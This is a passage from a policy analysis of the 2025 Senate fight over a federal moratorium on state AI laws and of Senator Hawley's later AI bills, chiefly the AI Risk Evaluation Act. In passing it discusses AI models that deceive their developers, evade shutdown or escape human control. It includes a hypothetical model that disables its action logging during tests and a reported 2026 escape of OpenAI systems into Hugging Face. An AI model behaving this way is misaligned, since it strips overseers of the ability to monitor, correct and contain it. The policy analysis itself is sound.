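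Her threat is better evidence of conviction than her words, because carrying it out would have meant opposing a bill that Trump badly wanted. But it does not show which of the two reasons moved her, and she never had to act on it.

Democrats were also objecting to the ban by then. On the day of Greene's post, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts said he would raise a point of order against any such moratorium in the Senate bill, according to his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). Jeff Merkley of Oregon told the Senate that a "blanket" ban was buried nearly 300 pages into the House bill, with no plan to deal with the technology's risks, according to the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). Cantwell cited Greene's opposition at a joint briefing on June 18 with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, saying that "even Marjorie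 Taylor Greene" wanted the language out. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, one from each party, joined the two senators.

### Governors, attorneys general and Republican senators

Republican governors were harder for the White House to ignore than Democrats were. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, wrote to congressional leaders on behalf of herself and 16 others. None of them was asking for AI to slow down. According to Woolf, the letter backed the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" before objecting to the loss of state powers.

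Many state attorneys general also objected. The Verge put the number at 37, while *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, put it at 40. These officials had an institutional interest, since their job is to enforce state law.

The opponents were also closer to public opinion than the moratorium's supporters were. Salon cited a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats worried that AI regulation would not go far enough. Only 21 per cent of American adults worried that it would go too far.

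In the Senate, Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium early and without qualification. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Hawley was among the first lawmakers to say they had to "burn this proposal to the ground". On June 24, Hawley promised on Steve Bannon's show to get it out of the bill. Three days later, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats (including two independents) seemed ready to strike the moratorium, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them. The Republican opponents included Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky, and Woolf also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn had been the most outspoken Republican critic, which made her the obvious person for Cruz to bargain with.

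### The Blackburn-Cruz deal

Blackburn's main concerns were children and performers. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry, and she had sponsored federal bills on children's online safety and on AI imitations of artists. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five and to exempt some state laws on both subjects. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cited a Politico report that she also hoped the deal would help persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

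Under the agreed text, a state that took the new money could not, for five years, enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The text exempted general laws that also applied to AI, such as those on deceptive business practices, children's safety online, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But these laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

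Suppose a state had required chatbots to stop a conversation and offer a helpline when a child mentioned suicide. The state would have said that this was a child safety law and therefore exempt. A chatbot company could have replied that a law written for chatbots is not a general law, and that a burden that falls only on AI is disproportionate almost by definition. Judges might have rejected these arguments, but the state would have had to go to court to find out, possibly with broadband money at risk.

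Public Citizen, a consumer group quoted by Cantwell's staff in a Senate Commerce Committee collection of reactions, called the new language a Trojan horse that would undermine every state consumer protection law. That probably goes too far, since many ordinary consumer laws barely burden AI. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, the R Street Institute said the deal had clarified the exemptions. Cantwell said the deal did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" and was another giveaway to technology companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

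The examples of exempt laws did not include testing for loss of control. The text barred most state requirements on the design, performance or documentation of AI models, and a state law on frontier AI safety would consist almost entirely of such requirements. Blackburn had been willing to give up this kind of state regulation for five years in exchange for protecting children and artists. She may not have thought about frontier safety, but either way it was not one of her demands.

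### June 30 to July 1, hour by hour

On Monday morning nearly everyone thought the deal would pass. The Senate was about to begin a "vote-a-rama", in which senators may offer unlimited amendments to a budget bill and vote on them one after another. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge, July 2025), Nguyen reconstructed the next twenty hours from interviews with people on both sides.

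At 8 a.m. Mike Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of "War Room" to attack the moratorium. Davis is a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project and was close enough to Trump to text him. Bannon thought an hour was a lot to ask. The budget bill contained many other things he wanted his audience to lobby for, and he had assumed the populists would accept anything Blackburn accepted. Davis told him that the compromise was worse than the original. The compromise halved the length of the ban, but Davis's claim had some basis because the burden test put a new condition on general laws.

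Davis and Bannon spent hours on air telling viewers to call their senators and stop what they called "AI amnesty". By Davis's own count, 3,000 people contacted their own senators 9,000 times, which would be about 170 contacts for each Republican senator if all of them went to Republicans. Offices would notice that many calls in a day, but a few thousand callers are a tiny part of the electorate.

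As soon as Davis was off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn. He said he told her that his audience loved her and would support her with as many calls and messages as she needed, and that she did not have to compromise. By 2 p.m. technology company lobbyists were hearing that she might offer an amendment to remove the moratorium. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his show that she had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide told reporters that she had not, and for two hours it was unclear who was right.

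Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m. In a statement, she called Cruz's language unacceptable and warned that it could let Big Tech keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to strike the whole provision. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on. At around 10 p.m., Cruz told a reporter that the night was young.

Cruz's best remaining hope was President Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend. A public endorsement from him might have won back wavering Republicans. They had reason to fear crossing him. Two days earlier, Thom Tillis of North Carolina had announced his retirement after criticising the budget bill, and Thierer told Nguyen that many Republicans feared a primary challenge if they opposed Trump's priorities. Davis said that he texted Trump and urged him to stay neutral, while Sacks,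 Lutnick and Cruz pressed for support. A rumour spread that Trump would make a statement at 1 a.m., but he made none then or later that night.

The matter reached the floor after 4 a.m. Cruz called up the compromise, said that Trump had described it to him as "a terrific agreement", and complained that the other side had backed out. He blamed outside interests, including Communist China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the head of a teachers' union and "radical leftwing groups". He left out Bannon, Davis and the 17 Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

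Blackburn thanked him for his work and admitted the language had problems. She argued that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI imitations, while the states had acted to protect children and entertainers. She asked for a recorded vote. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Tillis casting the only vote against it.

### Who changed Blackburn's mind

Nguyen's Republican and industry sources gave all the credit to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, the safety group that had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, mostly agreed. He told her that events had basically gone the way the two men described them on Bannon's show. After publication, Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal, and The Verge added the denial to the article.

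Blackburn had another good reason to leave the deal. Late on Sunday the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had circulated an analysis of its text, concluding that the exemptions might not protect the laws she cared about. Advocacy groups spent Monday getting the analysis to the Senate's leaders. Transformer gave much of the credit to LawAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode.

These explanations fit together quite well. On "War Room", Bannon and Davis attacked a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protections for children and artists, much the same point the lawyers were making. The analysis gave Blackburn a reason to think she had made a bad deal, and the callers showed her that Republican voters would back her if she withdrew. A senator has every incentive to credit the text for her change of mind, and a broadcaster to credit his audience. Bannon knew her decision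 two hours before she announced it, so he was clearly in close touch with her, but that does not prove he convinced her.

### The arithmetic of the vote

Blackburn's amendment needed a majority. The 47 Democrats, Hawley and Paul made 49 votes, and Blackburn made 50. A tied amendment fails, as three others did 50 to 50 in the same sitting (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025). Collins made 51. If Johnson was also firmly against the moratorium, as Woolf's account suggests, Blackburn's defection had already secured a majority. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor of the amendment, which would give the moratorium's opponents a vote or two to spare.

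Once the amendment had a majority, a Republican who still supported the moratorium could not save it by voting no. A no vote would only have put the senator on record against protecting children from AI, with no statement from Trump to justify the vote, so the senator had nothing to lose by voting yes. Cruz voted yes, although he had written the Senate's moratorium and had defended the deal minutes earlier. So did Moreno, who had argued in May that the country could not have a patchwork of fifty states.

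The 99 votes therefore do not show how many senators opposed the moratorium. At most six of the 52 Republicans who voted yes can be connected with the opposition before the roll call (Hawley, Paul, Blackburn, Collins, Johnson and Murkowski). The other 46 may have included quiet opponents, but senators who only wanted to put an embarrassing episode behind them would have voted the same way. If Blackburn had accepted Cruz's offer of a voice vote, the amendment would still have passed, but without a recorded count.

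Nguyen took the 99 to 1 result as a demonstration of the populists' political capital, but their achievement was probably smaller and came earlier. They helped to win over one senator on Monday afternoon, when one or two votes decided the question, and helped to keep the president quiet until the vote. That took considerable skill, but it does not mean that they could command 52 Republican senators on AI.

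The lone no vote is also a poor measure of belief. Observers at the time said Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. His record fits, since he also voted no on the four recorded votes before this one and on the one after it. This is weak confirmation, because most Republicans voted no on those five as well. Still, he had just announced his retirement and had no primary to fear, and nothing about his vote shows that he was the only senator who believed in the moratorium.

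### The reasons people gave

The arguments people made are better evidence of what they cared about than the votes, which reveal little. The main reasons opponents gave in speeches, letters and public statements fall roughly into the following groups.

| Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Protecting children | Blackburn, Davis, Cantwell, Texas state senator Angela Paxton |
| Protecting artists and copyright | Blackburn, Davis |
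| The powers of the states | Greene, the 17 governors, Blackburn |
| Distrust of Big Tech | Bannon, Davis, Blackburn, Cantwell |
| Unfair treatment of conservatives | Blackburn, Davis |
| Other consumer protection, such as rules on robocalls and self-driving cars | Cantwell |
| Unknown future capabilities | Greene |

Loss of control does not appear in any of these statements. Cruz and Blackburn did not mention it in the speeches before the vote, nor did the governors in the passage explaining their objection. Davis told Nguyen he had lobbied the White House because AI "oligarchs" wanted to steal copyrights, harm children for profit and silence conservatives. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published her account a week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025). The rest of its title names the winners as children, creators and conservatives.

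Some opponents of the ban may have worried about loss of control without saying so. People who want to strike a provision from a bill use the arguments that will win votes, and a senator from Tennessee was always going to respond better to concerns about musicians and children than to warnings about a runaway superintelligence. Paxton told the Associated Press that AI was "powerful and potentially dangerous", though she was arguing for state laws to protect consumers and children. The safety groups that joined the campaign had more extreme dangers in mind but did not need to make them the public case.

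Even so, Transformer judged the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. It cited Blackburn, who accepted the moratorium when she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists, and rejected it when she found that it might not. The newsletter bet that a moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The bet is reasonable, because the deal as Blackburn first understood it was already fairly close to such a moratorium, and it seemed to have the votes on Monday morning. It is hard to be sure, though, because Hawley and Paul had refused the deal even with the exemptions, and objections about states' rights would have applied to a narrow moratorium too.

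Thierer, who had wanted the moratorium to pass, took a similar view of his opponents, telling the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. He and Transformer wanted opposite outcomes, so their agreement makes this explanation somewhat more credible. Republican leaders in the House were already talking about another attempt at preemption.

In June, Bannon had said of AI that "it must be stopped", but he sounded different after his side won the vote. He told Nguyen that the vote was "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution, but then said he was not against AI, only "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". He named the four as Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sacks, and later added a fifth, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He complained that these men did not have the country's interests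 at heart. By that account, regulation and better people in charge would meet his objection, which is a much milder position than wanting AI stopped.

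## Hawley's AI bills with Blumenthal, July 2025 to spring 2026

The 99 to 1 vote left the states free to regulate AI but created no federal rules. Between July 2025 and February 2026, Hawley sponsored or cosponsored at least six bills that would have created some. Four were with Richard Blumenthal, his partner on the 2023 licensing framework. Only one of the six, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), deals directly with loss of control. The two senators introduced it on September 29, 2025.

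### What the Risk Evaluation Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers "advanced" AI systems, which it defines by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a company gets 40 per cent of that in practice, reaching the threshold would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, which only a rich company can afford. But the bill also applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so it could reach a small firm that reworks a large model somebody else has released.

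Such a threshold is easy to apply, because a company knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy. It is a cruder measure of danger, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This requirement fits Hawley's distrust of agencies, but Congress is slow, so the threshold could easily become outdated.

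The Department of Energy would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experience with secret technical work.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the department whatever it needed on request. That could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a company that handed over the weights would be giving the government a working copy of its most valuable product.

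Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. The fine for breaking the duties or the deployment ban would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The programme would test systems using red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would arrange independent assessments where feasible, send each developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain the risks it found. It would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent or escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to draft options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

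The secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements, and propose automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Licensing was central to the 2023 framework, but this bill only requires the secretary to recommend it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill provides no money for it.

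### One model from training to release

A company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations may have duties under the bill from the first day of training, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Or its duties may begin only when the run passes 10²⁶ operations, because a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than that amount. Either way, the company does not have to tell the department that it has started training, and the department cannot order it to stop.

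Training ends in April, and the company's engineers start using the model to write software. Deployment means giving somebody access "outside the custody of the developer", so this internal use doesn't count. The company can continue it indefinitely, but must still answer any request from the department.

In May the department asks for the weights and tests the model. In 3 trials out of 100, the model switches off the software recording its actions. The department describes this in its report and recommends precautions. The company thinks the tests were unrealistic, changes nothing and releases the model in June.

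That release is probably lawful under the bill's wording. The company took part and supplied the materials, which is all the ban on deployment requires, and the bill sets no pass mark.

If the company refuses to hand over the weights, releases the model on June 1 anyway and withdraws it at the end of June 30, thirty days of fines at $1 million or more a day come to at least $30 million. The refusal is itself a violation, so fines could have started in May, before anyone outside the company had used the model. It is unclear whether refusing and deploying on the same day would count as one violation or two. If they count as two, the minimum for June is $60 million.

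A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 4 per cent of its revenue. A company in a close race with its competitors might decide to pay. The fine could deter it only if the authorities went well above the minimum. The bill allows higher fines but gives no guidance on them.

### How the bill defines the dangers

The programme would mainly estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers a loss-of-control scenario, scheming behaviour, a risk that an enemy will turn the system into a weapon, a threat to critical infrastructure, "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and an attempt at any of these.

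Damage to jobs and competition fits poorly with the other risks in the bill. Even if a red team shows that a model can do an accountant's work, it can't test whether employers will dismiss their accountants. A model that worked perfectly might also do more damage to the labour market than one that misbehaved. But including this kind of damage lets Hawley present a bill about testing frontier AI as a bill to protect workers.

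The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad, as the example of the swearing chatbot showed. It also omits whether anybody can regain control of the system, which most people would consider the essential part. A system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators meets the definition even if they notice at once and switch it off. Of the seven kinds of behaviour, only subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms" clearly concerns the ability to correct a system, and only the final catch-all requires any harm.

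This matters less than it might, because a loss-of-control scenario triggers no penalty and the definition only determines what the department measures. But the definition could make those measurements useless. Every large model probably breaks one of its developer's rules occasionally, so on a literal reading the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario would be close to 100 per cent for all of them. The department would have to grade incidents by severity for its figures to distinguish a chatbot being rude from a system copying itself to another company's computers.

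Scheming behaviour is a much narrower idea from AI safety research. The bill defines it as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding what the system can do or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism. A chatbot that tells a child it is human would not be scheming under this definition, because the child neither designed nor operates it. The victim of scheming is usually the company, whereas Hawley's complaints about technology firms since 2017 had all been about what the firms did to other people, so this part of the bill is hard to explain as hostility to the companies.

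Artificial superintelligence has to meet three conditions:

- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments.
- It can "match or exceed" human performance in most domains, a lower bar than the usual idea of AI that is far better than people.
- It may be able to change itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

The third condition makes danger part of the definition, so a machine with the same abilities that plainly could not escape its makers would not count as superintelligence. None of the three conditions depends on whether the machine belongs to Google, a university or the government.

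### What the senators said about it

The sponsors described the bill differently to different audiences. A memo they gave Axios for *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* used loss-of-control scenarios and weaponisation as its examples of adverse incidents. Hawley's own statement, in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), did not mention loss of control. He complained that the risks of Big Tech's technology were growing "unchecked and underreported", and said that Congress must not put AI ahead of national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Blumenthal's statement named infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

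Unusually, the press statements about S. 2938 were less dramatic than the bill itself, which raises the possibility of threats to humanity's existence and the nationalisation of an industry. Hawley may have taken those dangers seriously but judged that voters would care more about their jobs. Or somebody else may have supplied the alarming passages, and he may have accepted them for the sake of the rest. Blumenthal is an obvious candidate, since he asked about "safety brakes" in 2023. But Hawley is the bill's lead sponsor, so its contents are better evidence of his views than the joint framework was.

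### The objections

Libertarians disliked the bill immediately. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* said it would require the Energy Department's "testing and approval before deployment", and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

Ball's objection still has force even though the department would have no explicit power to reject a model. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests, does not explain what participating involves and offers no appeal. A hostile energy secretary could keep asking for more material, and a company that released its model before answering would risk the daily fine. The department could therefore block a release through delay, without ever finding that the model was dangerous. A deadline of, say, 60 days would remove most of this problem and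 leave the testing intact.

Reason also argued that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products when they could be maintaining America's lead in AI. The money probably matters little to the largest developers, since they already test their own models, and few others could reach the threshold. The lost time could matter more. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that if Silicon Valley is right to predict that AI could "supersede human intelligence", Congress needs to get serious about oversight (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

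This is a good argument for testing, because a company that tells investors it is building something enormously powerful can hardly say the government has no reason to look at it. It is a weaker answer to concerns about delay, because delaying such a powerful technology would also do more harm, especially if a rival country did not delay its own.

The White House was moving in the opposite direction. Trump's AI Action Plan, published two months before the bill, emphasised innovation and removing barriers, as FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* pointed out. Hawley was concerned about China, though, and earlier in 2025 he had introduced a bill to ban importing Chinese AI technology and exporting American AI technology to China. On paper, S. 2938 would also apply to foreign developers, since it covers systems deployed in "interstate or foreign commerce",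 but it would be harder to enforce against a Chinese company that had put its weights on the internet.

Finally, Reason criticized Hawley's motive. He had said on X that Congress could not let American jobs take a back seat to AI, and the magazine thought the danger of imminent job losses was overblown. It may have been right about jobs, but that has no bearing on whether a model can deceive its developers.

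Some supporters of testing, as well as opponents, worry about security. The department might end up holding the weights of every frontier model in the country, which would make it a very attractive target for spies. The bill calls for classified testing but sets no rules for storing the weights. The department could reduce the risk by testing models on the companies' own computers, which the bill seems to allow.

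### A careful company that loses control

Would the bill do anything if a well-intentioned company spent heavily on safety and still built a model that deceived it?

The bill would help in some ways. Its duties apply to every developer above the threshold, whether or not the developer has done anything wrong. Outside testers would look for deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and they might find something the company's own staff had missed. The company would get a report and advice on containment, which a careful company would presumably follow, so the lack of a pass mark would matter less than with a reckless one.

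The main weakness is that the bill's ban on deployment would not stop a model from escaping before release. OpenAI's systems were still being tested in 2026 when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The department could have asked about the models beforehand only if it had known that they existed and were worth asking about. The bill also does not require companies to report a loss of control.

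The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noticed the problem in November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. MIRI is a non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. A member of its governance team assessed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) and was enthusiastic, finding only "a handful of small issues". The assessment praised the disclosure of nearly everything about a system before release, the attention to loss of control and scheming, and the deadline for a permanent plan. The assessment also took the bill's mention of nationalisation as a sign that the sponsors were serious about superintelligence.

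MIRI criticized the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or before internal use. This is slightly too harsh, since the department could ask a developer for information at either stage, but it is right in practice, because a company could train and use a model for months without anyone in government knowing to ask. MIRI also objected that the bill had nothing on other countries. It argued that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and wanted the permanent plan to explain how the United States could get assurance about development abroad, most likely through international agreements.

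MIRI also acknowledged that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon. MIRI therefore supports it as a first step, and a fairly small one by its standards. The bill would mostly give Congress information, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on it. If a dangerous model appeared in the meantime, the department could recommend containment but not order it.

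By the summer of 2026 the House had a stronger proposal, the FRONTIER Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill would let the government act while a company was losing control of its model, even if the company had been careful.

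Even so, S. 2938 does better on the second test than most of Hawley's earlier proposals. Its reference to nationalisation is harder to classify. Nationalising superintelligence would satisfy someone who distrusted private companies, but a government laboratory could lose control of it too. The bill calls for options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, which leaves open whether the government would stop the technology or take it over.

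### Lawsuits over data and dangerous products

Hawley's other bills of the period more closely resembled his earlier work. Three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, he and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue anyone who used their personal data or copyrighted work without "express, prior consent", including to train a generative AI system. Under the text in AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025* (2025), a successful plaintiff could recover the largest of actual losses, three times the profits from the misuse, or $1,000, and could also receive punitive damages.

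Under the $1,000 minimum, a company that had trained a model on the work of 500,000 writers without permission would owe them at least $500 million if they all sued and won. They could sue together, because the bill would void agreements that force people into private arbitration or stop them from joining a class action. A company also could not avoid liability by burying consent in its terms of service.

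Hawley's reasons for the bill were all about AI companies' conduct. "AI companies are robbing the American people blind," he said in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025). The bill might slow AI development by making training data scarce and expensive, but it would slow safe and unsafe models alike.

The AI LEAD Act, which the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley as co-sponsor, is more relevant. It would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about what a system does. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared the bill to the law on toys, which lets parents sue the maker if a defective toy car injures their child. The bill's most prominent supporters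 were parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots. Encode, one of the groups that had fought the moratorium, also endorsed it.

The most important provision for frontier AI is in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), which would make a developer liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". Even a careful company would therefore have a financial reason to hold back a model that it could not fully control.

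Two things limit its usefulness against loss of control. First, the defect must exist "at the time of sale or distribution", so a company could argue that a model which escaped during testing was never a product. Second, a lawsuit comes after the harm. The threat of one works well when the company could pay for the likely damage, but much less well when the damage would exceed everything the company owns or, in the worst case, cause human extinction and leave nobody to sue. Hawley returned to liability for AI agents in September 2026.

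### Children, jobs and electricity

The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the autumn of 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot providers check their users' ages and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime for companies to "knowingly or recklessly" offer minors chatbots that simulate sexually explicit conduct, according to *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Hawley's office said that encouraging minors to harm themselves would be a crime too. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups thought the language too broad.

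Hawley's bill with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require much less of companies. Large employers and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the figures, but the bill would not prevent them from laying people off. Like the Risk Evaluation Act, it would gather facts about a danger that experts disagree about and leave the response to a later Congress.

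In February 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal turned to electricity with the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, which covers data centres that need 20 megawatts or more. New ones would have to get all their power, including backup power, from sources separate from the public grid. Existing ones could stay on the grid for up to ten years if they held a yearly renewable certificate showing that they were not raising anyone's electricity bills. An operator that was raising bills could pay credits to offset the increase. E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* described the bill as one of the more aggressive on the subject.

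In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026), a release from his office, Senator Hawley argued that families should not have to pay for data centres' growing electricity demand. The release also quoted Trump as saying that he never wanted data centres to raise Americans' electricity bills. The bill could slow frontier AI by making computation more expensive, but it would not restrict training by a company that built its own power station. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, the same as for deploying a frontier model in defiance of the Energy Department.

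### How far the bills got

| Bill | Harm addressed | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, with Blumenthal | Use of personal data and creative work without consent | Right to sue, with damages of at least $1,000 a person | In committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, and damage to infrastructure, liberties, competition and jobs | Federal testing, disclosure to the government, plan for permanent oversight | In committee |
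| AI LEAD Act, with Durbin | Injuries and losses caused by defective AI products | Right to sue developers and some users | In committee |
| GUARD Act, with Blumenthal | Sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence among minors | Ban on AI companions for minors, age checks, criminal penalties | Approved by committee, awaiting a Senate vote |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, with Warner | Layoffs connected with AI | Reports to the Department of Labor | In committee |
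| GRID Act, with Blumenthal | Higher electricity bills | Data centres move off the grid | In committee |

Only the GUARD Act made much progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, with parents of dead and injured children in the room, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. At the meeting, Hawley said that people often hear AI will strengthen families and workers, and called this "a choice, not an inevitability", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The full Senate had not voted on the bill by December. Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reported that in November Hawley was close to getting a different child protection measure into the annual defence bill that would let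 more victims of sexual exploitation sue online platforms.

The Risk Evaluation Act had a harder path because it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had written the Senate's version of the moratorium and had blocked Hawley's first AI bill in 2023. Marsha Blackburn became a co-sponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn, who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. Her support also suggested that her interests had widened, since in the deal with Cruz the previous summer she had been willing to give up state rules on frontier models for five years.

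Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking Senate leaders for a vote a year after introducing the bill. Any of the six bills not enacted by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

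## What the populist right said about superintelligence, September 2025 to March 2026

On September 4, 2025, 25 days before he introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that the government should inspect frontier AI systems. The conference, known as NatCon, is the main annual gathering of nationalist conservatives. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked for the Trump administration. Speakers on technology talked about AI this time. At earlier meetings, they had mostly discussed censorship, economic concentration and American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

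### Hawley on workers and human nature

Hawley opened with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He drew the moral that people are "creatures, not deities", and accused the AI industry's leaders of wanting to be gods. He traced their transhumanism to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that would rule everybody else. The phrase is weak evidence for that, and people can want to live longer without wanting to rule anyone. But this reading let him turn a religious objection into a populist one. He argued that farmers and construction workers make their living with their bodies, so a movement that despises the body has no place for them.

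Most of his predictions were about work. He cited a chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He said self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", and that factory and service workers would follow. He also warned of a caste system in which genetically modified people ruled the rest.

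Hawley mentioned superintelligence once in his speech, in a list of things the industry was racing towards, and did not mention AI that resists its makers. The machines he described do what their owners want. But he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", which implies that better-intentioned executives would not solve the problem. He then called this "only one possible future" and said AI could make workers more productive. He seems to have wanted to redirect the technology rather than stop it.

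His proposals were more radical than his bills:

- "Most jobs should be reserved for humans," he said. Only people should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents.
- Americans should have property rights in some of their data, and Congress should repeal Section 230 entirely.
- Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and should meet technical standards that protect children from harmful chatbots.
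- States should stay free to regulate AI while Congress works on its own laws.

None of Hawley's six bills from this period would reserve jobs for people. A ban on AI entering into contracts would also make it harder for an escaped system to rent computers or hire people openly, but he did not give that as a reason.

Hawley wanted the government to inspect frontier systems "so we can better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". That rationale concerns the companies' plans, whereas the bill he introduced that month included tests for scheming and escape from human control. He may have thought that a conservative audience would respond better to talk of truckers than of scheming AI. His staff apparently did not consider inspection a highlight of the speech, since *ICYMI* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) quoted the passages on the common man, lost jobs, children and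 human frailty but not the one on inspection.

### Miller's extinction argument

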